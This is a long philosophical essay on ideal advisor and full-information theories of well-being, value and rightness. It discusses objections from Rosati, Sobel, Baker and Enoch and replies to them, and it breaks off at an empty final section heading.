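If people changed, their values might change too. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, compares being good with being funny. If our sense of humour changed so much that nobody could find *The Simpsons* amusing, it seems natural to say that the programme would no longer be funny. López de Sa favours a version of Lewis's theory on which values depend on our dispositions in the same way. Lewis said that his own theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admitted that it "comes too close for comfort".

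One way to avoid that implication is to tie value to our actual dispositions. Cruelty would then still be bad in an imagined world where everyone was disposed to value it. But people in that world could be fully acquainted with kindness, which would still be a value, and feel no attraction to it. López de Sa argues that if values don't change with people's dispositions, their connection with motivation can't be explained. Lewis's theory therefore can't have both stable values and a reliable connection between values and what people want.

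Even among people who share our dispositions, the connection between value and motivation is weak. Suppose honesty is a value. For that to lead Ana to act honestly, she must have imagined honesty fully enough to desire to desire it, her desires must match the ones she wants to have, no stronger desire must get in the way, and she must be competent at acting on her desires. If any of these conditions fails, she may not act honestly. Lewis called his theory internalist because it makes a conceptual connection between value and motivation, but he accepted that the connection depends on all these conditions.

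The conditions still apply when someone judges that honesty is a value. Ana might make this judgement because she trusts other people who have done the imagining, while she herself has no desire for honesty and no wish to acquire one. Smith would call her irrational for lacking a desire to act honestly, at least if she judged that it was right for her to do so. Lewis's definition doesn't imply that she is irrational. In the symposium by Smith and colleagues, Smith says that a theory of rightness could be derived from Lewis's theory of value, but he isn't sure that it would solve the moral problem. His doubt is about the kind of internalism that Lewis's theory secures.

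Deriving such a theory of rightness would also take some work. Lewis held that consequentialism, the view that the goodness of outcomes determines which acts are right, is "all wrong as everyday ethics". Nolan sees a difficulty in explaining why people with well-ordered desires, if they pursue what is valuable, would obey a moral rule that sometimes forbids them to bring about the most value.

Nolan finds a possible answer in letters that Lewis wrote to the philosopher Philip Pettit in 1991. Lewis distinguished trying to have a valuable quality oneself from trying to make it widespread. Suppose that Ana could get five other people to keep their promises by breaking one of her own. She will break it if she wants promise-keeping to be as common as possible, but she will keep it if she values being someone who keeps her word. Nolan tentatively reads Lewis as making values of this personal kind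 central to morality. A duty to keep promises could then motivate Ana through her desires, as other values do and under the same conditions.

Of the five philosophers, only Smith accepts the practicality requirement.

| Philosopher | Idealized figure or standpoint | Method of idealization | Subject of the verdict | Must someone who accepts the verdict be moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | An impartial observer | Knowledge and vivid awareness of all non-ethical facts, without personal attachments | Rightness | No |
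| Brandt | Actual people | Repeated vivid exposure to available facts | Rational desire, and wrongness through the moral code such people would support | No, though those who have absorbed the code will be |
| Railton | The person herself for her own good; a social point of view for rightness | Full and vivid information, with everyone's interests counting equally for rightness | A person's good, and rightness | No, though learning what is good for us usually has some influence |
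| Lewis | "We", who may be everyone or only the speaker | The fullest imaginative acquaintance | Value | Only if several further conditions hold |
| Smith | The person herself | All relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and correct deliberation | Reasons and rightness | Yes, if she judges the act right for herself and is practically rational |

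## Rosati's objection that a fully informed self could not speak for us

Lonnie's better-informed self needs to know only a little more than Lonnie does to recommend clear fluids, and the advice is easy to accept. But ideal advisor theories also cover larger choices, such as what kind of person to become. To advise on those, the advisor has to know what each possible life would be like for the person living it. In her 1995 article, Rosati argues first that a person might have no reason to care what such an advisor wants, and then that no such advisor is possible.

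### An advisor with feelings the person lacks

We can illustrate both arguments with two lives that Norlin describes, one of sympathetic attention to other people and one of "resolute obtuseness". Suppose Max leads the obtuse life. He freely points out his friends' faults and failures and hardly notices how uncomfortable this makes them. According to full information accounts, whether a more sympathetic life would be better for Max depends on what a fully informed Max would want for him.

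The informed Max has to understand his friends' discomfort. Rosati argues that this takes empathy, an emotional capacity that the actual Max may lack. Once the informed Max has it, he will probably want Max to become more considerate. But Max may be unmoved when he hears this. He might say that someone who felt his friends' discomfort would naturally want him to stop causing it, but that he doesn't feel it. Norlin compares Max to a person who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

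Max's indifference is a problem for the theory only if a person's good has to connect with what he cares about. Rosati thinks it does. Her view, as Shemmer explains it, is that learning you would want something for yourself under the specified conditions should have some pull on you, even if you don't care about the thing itself. A weaker version requires only that you would care about the fact that you would want it. Both versions concern what can be good for someone, so you could accept either and still think that people can make moral judgements without being moved by them.

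The chocolate comparison may be unfair to the advisor. Someone who loves chocolate needn't understand anything that a chocolate-hater has missed, whereas the informed Max understands something about Max's friendships that Max doesn't. Rosati herself doesn't think a difference in personality is enough to discredit the advisor. In her view, we can give authority to the informed standpoint as long as it addresses the concerns that made us seek it. If Max has begun to wonder why his friends no longer call, an advisor who understands their feelings can help with a question he already has.

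Rosati also worries that acquiring so much knowledge would change Max's personality in so many ways that it might give him repugnant traits. For example, vividly experiencing hundreds of cruel lives might give the fully informed Max a taste for cruelty, and the actual Max would then have good reason to ignore his advice.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that the changes the theory describes are beneficial. If "beneficial" means "good for Max", this reply is circular, just as requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be. Beaulieu could say instead that the changes correct Max's mistakes, but a taste for cruelty needn't involve a factual mistake.

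Beaulieu has a better answer to another of Rosati's complaints, that the theory identifies a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person she should be. Max might admire considerate people although he has no inclination to behave like them. Beaulieu proposes counting such personal ideals among his motives. The informed Max would then start from Max's own admiration for considerate people, and his advice would be less alien to Max. This proposal doesn't help if Max is entirely content to be obtuse.

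Shemmer proposes that an advisor's recommendation should count only if the advisor could, in principle, justify it to somebody whom the actual person has good reason to trust. In his example, someone's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and then wants his actual self to convert too. This advice would fail the test if converting would be unreasonable for the actual person. The same test would protect Max from tastes that his advisor happened to pick up. However, Shemmer concludes that a theory with this limit no longer matches our intuitive idea of well-being.

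### Two characters and nobody to compare them

So far Rosati has granted that the informed Max could exist. Her second argument is that he could not, because nobody could fully appreciate both of Max's possible lives and then compare them.

You can compare liquorice ice cream with peach by tasting one and then the other, because neither changes what you like. But in choosing between the sympathetic life and the obtuse one, Max is choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. His advisor must be hurt when a friend is hurt to appreciate the sympathetic life from the inside, but must not be to appreciate the obtuse life, since much of its comfort comes from not noticing. If the advisor keeps his sympathy while imagining the obtuse life, he will imagine feeling guilty at dinner, though the obtuse Max never feels that guilt.

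The advisor could perhaps take on each character in turn, but he would still need some character with which to compare the lives. A sympathetic advisor would probably favour the sympathetic life, while an obtuse one might see no value in it. Rosati thinks that an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that he would have no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

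Shemmer accepts this argument against the usual versions of the theory. Norlin is less convinced, and points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems. We do sometimes compare characters we have had at different times. A man who was callous at twenty and is kind at fifty can remember how little other people's troubles bothered him. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, Beaulieu argues similarly that enough memory would let an advisor appreciate differing viewpoints. But the kind man judges his youth from a kind man's point of view, and his callous younger self might have judged his later life just as harshly.

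Gwern also describes a 2006 dissertation in which Anton Tupa denies that the advisor has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. Tupa doubts that knowing what an experience is like is evaluative in any important sense. If he is right, the informed Max could know how uncomfortable his friends are without feeling anything on their behalf. He would then need no new emotional capacity, so both of Rosati's arguments would lose a premise. But this reply is hard to reconcile with Brandt, Railton and Lewis's reasons for requiring vividness or imaginative acquaintance. They thought that a person could know a fact and still fail to respond to it properly because he hadn't imagined it vividly enough.

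Norlin suggests defining full information as everything a person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know about their options. Rosati's arguments apply to the second definition but may not apply to the first. Under Norlin's definition, the informed Max would learn as much about his friends' feelings as Max could, and would never have to become a chameleon. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such an account, since she appeals to what people would care about in "ordinary optimal conditions", when they are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Roberto Fumagalli's recent *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* also separates informed preferences from ideal ones and defends a theory based on informed preferences.

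How well this works depends on where we set the limit. Brandt uses only the information available in the person's own day. Don Loeb, in a 1995 article on full-information theories, objects that this makes people's good implausibly relative to the science of their time. For example, it seems to imply that lemons were not good for a sailor with scurvy until there was evidence that they cured it. Norlin's version avoids this result because the sailor was capable of learning the fact. But it has trouble with Max, because if he cannot grasp what sympathy adds to a friendship, his advisor won't grasp it either and may conclude that Max is missing nothing.

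### Living every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reached a conclusion similar to Rosati's by asking how an advisor could become acquainted with every life a person might lead. He argued that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. He called the full-information approach "unworkable," though he later defended idealization.

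If the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, his memories will change the later lives. An advisor who remembers kisses from hundreds of earlier lives cannot find out what it would be like for Max to be kissed for the first time. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of President Kennedy's assassination, which would shock the advisor only once even if it happened in many of the lives. The order of the lives matters too, because an advisor who had just lived the sympathetic life would bring its sensitivities to the obtuse one. Loeb adds that repetition could make the advisor bored, bitter or indifferent.

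Sobel therefore considers an advisor who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. He would then have a genuine first kiss in every life. But remembering a life alongside hundreds of others may be very different from living it. The obtuse life felt comfortable while he lived it, but it may appal him once he also remembers being sympathetic. We would have to explain why his later reaction is the one that counts.

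Sobel also suspects that the process might drive the advisor insane. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson note in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) that we could require the advisor to be sane. But they add that anyone similar enough to Max to set the standard for his good might go insane, in which case the requirement would leave Max with no advisor.

Gwern thinks these worries treat the advisor too much like a human being, because a sufficiently powerful mind might remember a million lives without boredom or distress. This seems right, but it makes Rosati's argument about authority harder to answer. Max already wondered why he should care about the wishes of a more sympathetic Max, and he has even less reason to identify with a mind like this. A defender of the theory needs an advisor who is different enough from Max to survive remembering all those lives but still similar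 enough to speak for him.

Even a sane advisor might give terrible advice. Having known life at its best, he might view Max's ordinary life as we would view our own after severe brain damage, and decide that Max would be better off dead. Death may sometimes be better, but Sobel worries that the advisor would reach this verdict because Max's life is so much worse than his own, even if Max's life is quite good in itself. We could tell the advisor to ignore the contrast and consider only how good Max's life is, but that would again presuppose the standard that his wishes were meant to provide.

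Campbell thinks an advisor could compare lives reliably if he only had to say which of two lives felt better. The advisor loses himself in each life, as people do in a dream, and remembers it perfectly afterwards. He then compares every pair, and each life gets two points for a win, one for a rough tie and none for a loss. Suppose he can't separate lives X and Y, or Y and Z, but can tell that X felt better than Z. X then scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so he can rank all three lives even though two of the comparisons were rough ties.

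Campbell expects different advisors to agree on such a ranking, because how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life. An obtuse judge and a sympathetic judge who had both lived Max's two lives should agree about which felt better. But Campbell doesn't claim that this settles what is good for Max. The most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and he hopes that most of us, however well informed, would not want that life for ourselves. His proposal replaces the advisor's wishes with a measure of satisfaction, so anyone who thinks that more than satisfaction matters will still need to know what the advisor would want.

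### Too many ideal selves

The theory's problem may be that Max has too many possible advisors. Campbell quotes an argument for this from J. David Velleman's 1988 article on Brandt. Nobody can know everything, so a person's psychology would have to change a great deal before he could, and many different changes might make this possible. A Max who learned everything through greater empathy might want something different from a Max who learned it through better memory and calculation.

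Velleman also asked how the advisor should represent the facts. A photograph of a friend in tears, a written account of the evening and a statistic about lost friendships might convey much the same information to Max but affect his desires very differently. Unless we specify one way of informing him, there may be no answer to what he would want if he were fully informed, and we need a reason for whichever way we choose.

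Sobel raises a similar problem about time. People's outlooks change as they grow older, so someone's ideal self at twenty may give different advice from her ideal self at fifty. Privileging one age seems arbitrary. If we combine the advice instead, we have to decide how much weight each self gets. The problem would not arise if all the selves agreed, but that is a substantial assumption that needs defending.

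Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes choices in which your outlook depends on what you choose. In one case, if you marry, you will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and wish you had stayed single, but if you stay single, you will have less exacting standards and wish you had married. In another, you will prefer whichever life you end up with. Waiting to see which life you prefer won't tell you which is better for you, because your preference will depend on which one you chose.

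Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that idealization makes the problem worse. In Horne's example, Greenie wants health, happiness, meaningful relationships and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information, she might be equally drawn to becoming a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology banker. She might also find purpose and companionship as an eco-terrorist. If a single ideal self can appreciate all of these lives, she may have no basis for choosing among them. If no single self can, Greenie has several ideal selves, and the conservationist and the terrorist among them will be horrified by each other.

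Horne's solution is to let the actual Greenie decide, with complete freedom, which of her ideal selves has authority over her. In his view, choosing what to do is then partly choosing whom to be, and he thinks some reflective people already deliberate in roughly this way. The proposal also helps with Rosati's argument about authority, since Greenie can hardly complain that an advisor she picked is a stranger to her. But we consulted an ideal self because the actual one may be ignorant or confused, and Horne recognizes that letting the actual self choose seems to conflict with this purpose. Max, for example, might pick an advisor who admires his bluntness.

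Muehlhauser and Williamson consider a vote instead. They discuss coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament, where they would vote on the options and trade support. No version would have to live every life, so none would need amnesia, and the parliament could reach a result even if its members disagreed.

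No member of the parliament has experienced all the lives, so each may misjudge some of them. If most of the possible paths lead to madness, selecting members at random would produce a parliament of mad people. Muehlhauser and Williamson also think that the members might still regard an ordinary life as not worth living.

They argue that such flaws matter less for finding out what is good for someone than for defining it. Gwern similarly observes that Sobel's objections lose their force once we allow the advisor to make mistakes. That is reasonable when the advisor's wishes only track what is good for Max, just as a thermometer can be useful even if it is sometimes slightly wrong. But if the wishes constitute Max's good, they cannot be wrong about it, and a badly chosen parliament would change what was good for him.

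Someone who thinks that ideal desires constitute a person's good could still accept that some questions about that good have no answer. A commenter on Gwern's post points out that a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head, and suggests that two lives are incomparable if some well-informed selves recommend one and some the other. Incomparability seems acceptable for Greenie's choice between marine biology and climate science. It would be more worrying if it applied to most of a person's important choices.

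### Could an ideal agent know what she will choose?

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that full information and full rationality conflict even when there is only one life to consider. After some refinements, his argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent is already certain that she will do something, and her certainty doesn't come from deliberating about it, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
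2. Any perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible action.
3. An omniscient agent is certain of everything she will do, and her certainty doesn't depend on deliberation.

It follows that no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient.

Baker specifies where the certainty comes from because deciding to mow the lawn and therefore knowing that you will isn't odd. But if an infallible oracle has already told you that you will mow it, there seems to be nothing left to decide. He requires certainty because weaker knowledge still lets you consider what to do. You may know from experience that you won't finish a paper without a deadline and still sensibly consider finishing it, since, unlike an omniscient agent, you can think this time might be different.

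Baker aims the argument at theories like Smith's, which explain all reasons for action through an ideal agent. He takes no position on theories that deal only with a person's good or with moral obligation. Smith's 1994 account requires only relevant true beliefs, so Smith might reply that a fully rational Ana needn't know her own future choices. Baker answers that "relevant" can't mean "relevant to what she has reason to do", because that would make the account circular. On the definition Smith took from Williams, a fact is relevant if knowing it would affect what the agent is disposed to do. Knowing what she will do might affect Ana's dispositions by making her insensitive to other considerations, so Smith can't just assume that this knowledge is irrelevant.

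Smith could also reply that the fully rational Ana is forming a desire about what the actual Ana should do, not choosing whether to report her friend. A mother can be certain that she will want her sick child to recover, and this doesn't make her desire any less reasonable. But Smith requires the ideal agent to have deliberated correctly, so he would still need to explain how she could deliberate about what to want if she already knew the result.

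Baker's argument is compatible with someone else predicting what a rational agent will do. The conflict arises because the same agent has to both foresee the choice and make it. An unmoved predictor could know what Ana would choose as long as Ana didn't know.

### From a good life to a right act

Rosati's argument about authority is much weaker against theories of rightness. What is good for Max plausibly must appeal to him in some way, but it is less plausible that an act can be wrong for him only if its wrongness appeals to him. If he wants to know whether it is wrong to humiliate a friend in public, his lack of empathy is a reason to consult someone with more. Firth's ideal observer differs from Max even more than a fully informed Max would, but Firth never claimed that the observer was a version of Max or spoke for his interests.

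The argument is a bigger problem for Smith because he accepts the practicality requirement, which implies that Max is irrational if he judges it right to be kinder but has no desire to be. Max could answer that he has made no mistake and just feels differently from his advisor. Smith's best response is that full rationality includes imagining the facts properly, and that Max has failed to do this. But if someone could imagine his friends' discomfort accurately and still not care about it, Smith would need another reason for calling Max irrational.

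The coherence argument affects some theories of rightness more than others. When Ana considers reporting her friend, she needs to imagine a customer being injured and her friend losing his job. Most people can imagine both without changing their character, so a coherent advisor could probably judge this case. But on Railton's account of rightness, comparing Max's interest in speaking bluntly with his friend's interest in being spared means imagining being each of them, so we would have to take up both the obtuse and the sympathetic standpoint. Firth's observer must vividly picture every state of affairs but otherwise be a normal person. If Rosati is right that normal people cannot fully appreciate such different lives, these requirements conflict.

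Having many ideal selves is also a more serious problem for rightness than for welfare. Letting Greenie choose which ideal self guides her career may be attractive. But if her choice settled what was right, she could make it right to blow up a power station by picking the eco-terrorist. Smith's account rules this out only if all fully rational selves would agree, as he claims.

### What is left to predict

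If a fully informed and rational Ana is impossible, it is unclear what it would mean for the unmoved predictor to be accurate about her. On a standard account of "if" sentences about imagined situations, developed by Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, any such sentence is true when its first part is impossible. It would then be true that a fully rational Ana would want the actual Ana to report, and also true that she would want the actual Ana to stay silent. A system that chose between these two predictions at random would never be wrong. Some philosophers reject this account, but they would still have to explain what makes one prediction about an impossible person better than another.

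The system might instead predict what Ana would want after improvements that are possible, such as learning about the harm and picturing it clearly. There are many ways to improve her, so it would make many predictions. If it considers a thousand improved versions of Ana and all of them want her to report the mistake, it has found something definite about her without needing an advisor who knows everything. If 600 want her to report it and 400 don't, the system can predict the split accurately, but there is no single ideal desire for it to predict.

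If we added a rule such as majority vote, the system could predict the outcome. But a rule that gave more weight to the versions who know Ana's friend best might produce the opposite outcome, and the system could predict that correctly too. To learn from these predictions whether Ana should report, it would also need to know which rule, if either, is relevant to what is right.

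## Enoch's objection that idealizing lacks a rationale

Even if we could answer Rosati and a fully informed Ana were possible, we would still need a reason to ask what she wants rather than what the actual Ana wants. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that many defenders of ideal advisors cannot give the natural reason, which is that the actual Ana might get things wrong. In their view the advisor's desires settle what Ana ought to do, so there is no independent fact for Ana's own desires to get wrong.

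### A watch that cannot be wrong

Enoch compares idealizing a person with improving a watch. If a watch runs slow, charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism can make it more reliable. These improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch.

Now suppose the watch's reading determined the time. If it showed ten to three, it would be ten to three. A weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong, so you would no longer have the usual reason to charge the battery. Enoch concludes that the natural reason for improving a procedure applies only when the procedure tracks a truth independent of it.

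The same reasoning applies to Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk. If clear fluids are good for him whatever anyone wants, we can consult the better-informed Lonnie-Plus because he is better at detecting what is good for Lonnie, just as a charged watch is better at tracking the time. But if Lonnie-Plus's wishes are what make something good for Lonnie, we can't give that reason. Somebody else could propose that Lonnie's own craving determines what is good for him, and we would need another reason to prefer Lonnie-Plus's wishes.

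Enoch aims the argument at response-dependence theories, which hold that facts about what is good or right consist in how people respond to things, or would respond under certain conditions. He thinks the idealizing versions all "fall prey to a single objection", whether they concern welfare, reasons or morality. Railton may be able to avoid it by idealizing for the natural reason, since he holds that Lonnie-Plus's wants only track what is good for Lonnie. Anyone who thinks ideal desires constitute what is good or right needs a different reason to idealize.

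### Four reasons to idealize

Enoch thinks such theories face a dilemma. A theory that relies on actual desires has a clear rationale, because it connects what is good for people with what they care about, but it implies that milk is good for Lonnie. A theory that relies on ideal desires gives better answers, but the obvious explanation is that there were already right answers for it to match. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that ideal desires always give the right answers, so his objection doesn't depend on Rosati's doubts about advisors.

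Enoch considers four reasons for idealizing. One is the natural reason, that it helps us track an independent truth. Another is that a theory with idealization gets the right answers. He replies that many different theories could fit the same judgements. A long list of the acts that Ana ought to do would fit them too, but it wouldn't explain why she ought to do them. As Sobel reads him, Enoch doesn't think the simplicity of an ideal-desire theory is enough to make up for this.

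Sobel doubts that these two reasons explain why so many philosophers have been drawn to idealization. Critics often complain that we can know little about what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging a theory to produce particular answers would surely have picked an advisor whose wishes were easier to discover.

The third reason comes from how we justify our opinions about value. Lewis observed that when we are unsure whether something would be good, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the result more when we have imagined it well. He could claim that his theory describes what we already assume when we do this. Enoch thinks the practice instead supports the view that ideal responses track value. In his view, people try to imagine solitude vividly because they believe, perhaps without noticing, that this will help them detect a value that is already there. Even if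 that belief is false, it is the best explanation of what they do.

A philosopher who gives the fourth reason concedes this point. She could accept that ordinary thinking about value assumes independent facts, deny that there are any, and propose a revised concept that keeps as much of the old one as possible. Enoch admits that his arguments don't count against idealizing on these grounds. He says that such a philosopher is "in better shape", though she must still show that the revised concept is a good one. His official conclusion is therefore limited to the claim that only a revisionary theory is likely to have a justification for idealizing that isn't ad hoc.

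How much Enoch has conceded depends on how many of his targets are revisionary. Sobel counts Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams as revisionary. If Sobel is right, Enoch's conclusion is considerably weaker than it first appears. Smith is harder to include because he presents his account of reasons as a platitude, and so claims to describe a concept we already have. If ordinary thinking assumes independent facts, as Enoch believes, the concession doesn't help Smith.

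### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel accepts the challenge to find a fifth reason, one that a non-revisionary theory could also use. Suppose a researcher wants to find out which flavour of ice cream you like best. She cleanses your palate between samples, makes sure you are equally hungry for each one and varies the order. Otherwise you might rate the first flavour lower because you had just brushed your teeth. She can do all this double-blind, with no idea which flavour will win. She can justify each precaution without assuming that you have a favourite flavour independently of the test.

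The precautions do help to reveal a fact about what each flavour is like for you to eat, but not yet a fact about which flavour is best for you. Sobel thinks idealizing desires works the same way. It gives people an accurate impression of what their options would be like, and their reactions then determine what is good for them. He borrows a phrase from Sidgwick, who wrote of a "perfect forecast" that is emotional as well as intellectual.

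This forecast matters because a desire that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing itself. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, but the actual marriage would be unhappy. If she would lose the desire once she understood this, she doesn't really want that marriage. Sobel accepts that, in the ordinary sense, she does want to marry her sweetheart. But we can distinguish desires that respond to what their objects are actually like from those that don't, without first deciding what would be good for her.

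The distinction also seems natural for someone who thinks that desires make things good. If something is good for you because you want it, it is reasonable to check that you really want *it*. It would be much odder to give authority to the desires that are least responsive to their objects.

We can test the reply on the case of the woman who would be put off dinner with her friends if she kept picturing digestion. If understanding dinner accurately requires picturing digestion, Sobel's view implies that she doesn't really want dinner as it is, which seems wrong. I think his best answer is to emphasize what the evening would be like for her. She won't be thinking about her digestion while she eats, so an accurate forecast of the evening can leave it out.

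Sobel admits that the reply works only to the extent that an accurate forecast is possible. So his earlier doubts about whether anyone could get to know every possible life still need an answer.

### Are actual desires the starting point?

Sobel also challenges the assumption that actual desires are the natural starting point and that any departure from them needs special justification. Much of Enoch's objection depends on this assumption, since he allows that if the considerations behind response-dependence theories favoured neither actual nor ideal desires, it would be reason enough to prefer ideal desires that they give better answers.

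But Enoch thinks these considerations do favour actual desires. Williams wants a person's reasons to be able to explain her behaviour, and it is the actual person who behaves. Railton wants a person's good to engage her, and this also seems to concern her as she actually is.

Sobel replies that Williams and Railton deliberately set a weaker condition. Williams requires only that a reason be capable of moving someone, because he wanted to allow that people can fail to be moved by their reasons. For Railton, something can suit a person before she wants it. Butter pecan ice cream already suits you if you have never tried it but would love it. People who visit a new town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse to ask because the answers might give them unfamiliar desires.

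Relying on actual desires can even make a person's good more alien to them. Lewis's addict hates wanting his drug. If all his actual desires count equally, this unwanted desire helps determine what is good for him.

Donald Hubin takes a position between the two. He counts only what people actually want for its own sake, and uses information only to find out how they can get it. The man with the bottle of petrol wants a drink he will enjoy, and petrol won't give him one. We can explain his mistake without asking what he would want under other conditions. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, discusses a similar proposal from Regan Reitsma, on which any basic desire that can be satisfied provides a reason, though perhaps one that other considerations can defeat.

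Enoch replies to Hubin by asking why these desires count and others don't, which he considers the same question idealizers face. I think this is too quick. If you want to drink from a bottle only because you want gin, that desire depends on your desire for gin, which is an obvious reason to treat the desire for gin as more basic. The disadvantage of Hubin's approach is that information can never give anyone authoritative new ends. If Max is blunt and contented and doesn't care at all about his friends' feelings, learning about them can't give him a reason to be kinder unless kindness serves something else he wants. On an idealizing theory, learning about them can give him a reason, because vividly imagining his friends' discomfort might make him care.

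Information can therefore help people get what they already want, and it can also change what they want for its own sake. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have gone wrong by overlooking the very different roles it can play in a theory of this kind. In his view, the central idea of subjectivism does require idealizing people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

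Enoch replies to Sobel's defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He begins by observing that philosophers who explain normative facts by our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. A critic can still ask why the privileged ones should be those that are responsive to their objects. Hatred can rest on a perfectly accurate understanding of the person hated, and that accuracy doesn't seem to give it any authority.

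That example has some force against subjectivism in general, but less against the step from actual to informed desires. Sobel is answering the question of whether subjectivists can justify this step on their own terms. Subjectivists already believe that what people want for themselves determines what is good for them, so they have more reason to count an informed desire than a desire for something the person has misunderstood. I think the reply therefore explains why, for welfare, the advisor should be well informed.

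### What colour suggests about reasons

Jurjako takes up Enoch's challenge as it applies to a theory of reasons for action. On this theory, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when she is rational. If Ana, when rational, would be disposed to report her friend's mistake because a customer might get hurt, then the danger to the customer is a reason for her to report it.

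One of Jurjako's two defences is revisionary and uses a comparison with colour. Most of us think of greenness as a property that lettuce has regardless of who sees it. Suppose the science of vision persuades us that to be green is to look a certain way to ordinary perceivers in normal light. We would change our minds about what greenness is, but we would still call lettuce green, and we could still say that under a red lamp it looks black but isn't. So a theory can make colour depend on perceivers and still ignore what they see in bad light.

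The other defence is to deny that ordinary thinking assumes independent facts about reasons. Jurjako cites studies in which people's judgements about morality often don't clearly fit that assumption. Yifan Sun suggests that the results are better read as neutral. Jurjako replies that neutrality is enough, because Enoch's argument about our practices works only if ordinary thinking favours independent facts. If this is correct, Smith can defend his analysis as an account of the concept we already have.

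According to Jurjako, idealization is justified mainly because it lets us distinguish what seems to be a reason from what really is one. This seems insufficient to me. Consider the theory that Ana ought to do whatever she would want after a good night's sleep. Ana could be mistaken about what she would want then, so the theory distinguishes appearance from reality. But that doesn't explain why sleep should settle what she ought to do, and the same defence would work equally well for many other conditions.

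The comparison with colour has a similar limitation. Normal light can be defined as the light in which people usually look at things. But nobody has ever been in the situation of a fully informed advisor, so we can't define that situation as the normal one.

Attila Tanyi has a different worry about the comparison. He thinks reasons might lose their authority if they turned out to depend on us, while nothing very important changes if greenness does. Jurjako answers that the theory doesn't eliminate normativity, because it explains reasons in terms of rationality and doesn't try to reduce rationality to something wholly non-normative. The theory does give up the idea that reasons are necessary truths independent of anybody's mind.

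The change may be more serious for morality. Sun argues that a revised concept should preserve the point of the old one, and that moral reasons may lose their point if they come to depend on people's concerns. Jurjako suspects that moral practices would survive, because they help people live together and most of us, most of the time, will find it reasonable to follow them. But this doesn't imply that every rational person would, and Smith's definition of rightness requires more than that.

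### Correcting our responses to solve practical problems

In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen offers an answer designed for morality as well as welfare. It comes from David Hume and Adam Smith, who thought that we correct our responses because acting on uncorrected ones leads to outcomes we ourselves want to avoid. An ideal point of view is the one that most reliably helps us avoid those outcomes.

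A variation on the watch example shows how this meets the objection. If a village had no time apart from what people's clocks showed, no clock could be wrong about the time. But if the villagers kept missing appointments, they would still have a good practical reason to adjust their clocks, one that doesn't require an independent truth about what time it is.

If I act on whatever I happen to want, I may ruin my health or choose a drink that doesn't quench my thirst. Depending on the problem, it helps to gather information, think about my future desires or make my desires more coherent. Taken to the limit, these corrections lead to something like an ideal advisor, whose recommendations depend on what I am like.

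Moral corrections address another problem. We naturally favour ourselves and the people close to us, and since others favour different people, we end up in conflict. Hume thought this would lead to "perpetual contradictions". Kauppinen tentatively suggests that we solve this by taking up the point of view of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator whose emotions are otherwise normal. This spectator is close to Firth's ideal observer, but Kauppinen also explains why the spectator should be impartial.

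The account also lets different ideal figures disagree without contradiction. Kauppinen imagines Lady Giga, an entertainer who dresses with flair but treats her assistants badly. Good critics would endorse admiring her but impartial spectators would not, so she is aesthetically but not morally admirable.

I think this is the most promising reply for a theory of rightness, but its success depends on what problem morality is meant to solve. Kauppinen proposes that moral evaluation serves to avoid conflict between agents with competing goals, and so to satisfy more of their desires, whatever those are. Animals and infants can't take part in many of our conflicts, so a point of view that ignored their suffering might prevent conflict among adults just as reliably as an impartial one. If we reject that point of view because it leaves out beings who matter, we seem to be relying on a moral standard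 that the account has not yet explained. We could instead say that many of us care about animals and would be troubled by their suffering, but then what is right would depend on how many of us do.

### Letting people choose how to be idealized

A subjectivist might try to avoid choosing a standard by deferring to the person whose desires are in question. Rosati defends a view of this kind, on which a person's good depends on what they would want under conditions they themselves find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. If Ana trusts the opinions she reaches after talking to experienced colleagues, that would give us a reason to use those conditions rather than others.

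However, Ana may be just as divided about how to make up her mind as she is about reporting her friend. She may also choose badly, just as Max might if he could pick his own advisor. Suppose she prefers never to hear anything unpleasant about people she loves. If we let this preference decide how she is idealized, her advisor won't know about her friend's mistake. If we overrule it because a better-informed Ana would reject it, we are again relying on an idealization we haven't justified.

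Requiring that the person would approve of the idealizing process after going through it doesn't help much. People who join a cult often come to believe that joining it helped them see the truth. Almost any process that changes someone's values thoroughly enough could lead them to approve of it.

More information also won't always settle what Ana should want. She could know exactly what reporting the mistake would do to her friend and what silence might do to a customer, and still be torn between loyalty and honesty. Someone who wants the idealization to resolve this conflict has to say how much weight each desire should get, and we can't work that out from the facts about the mistake.

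### From welfare to rightness

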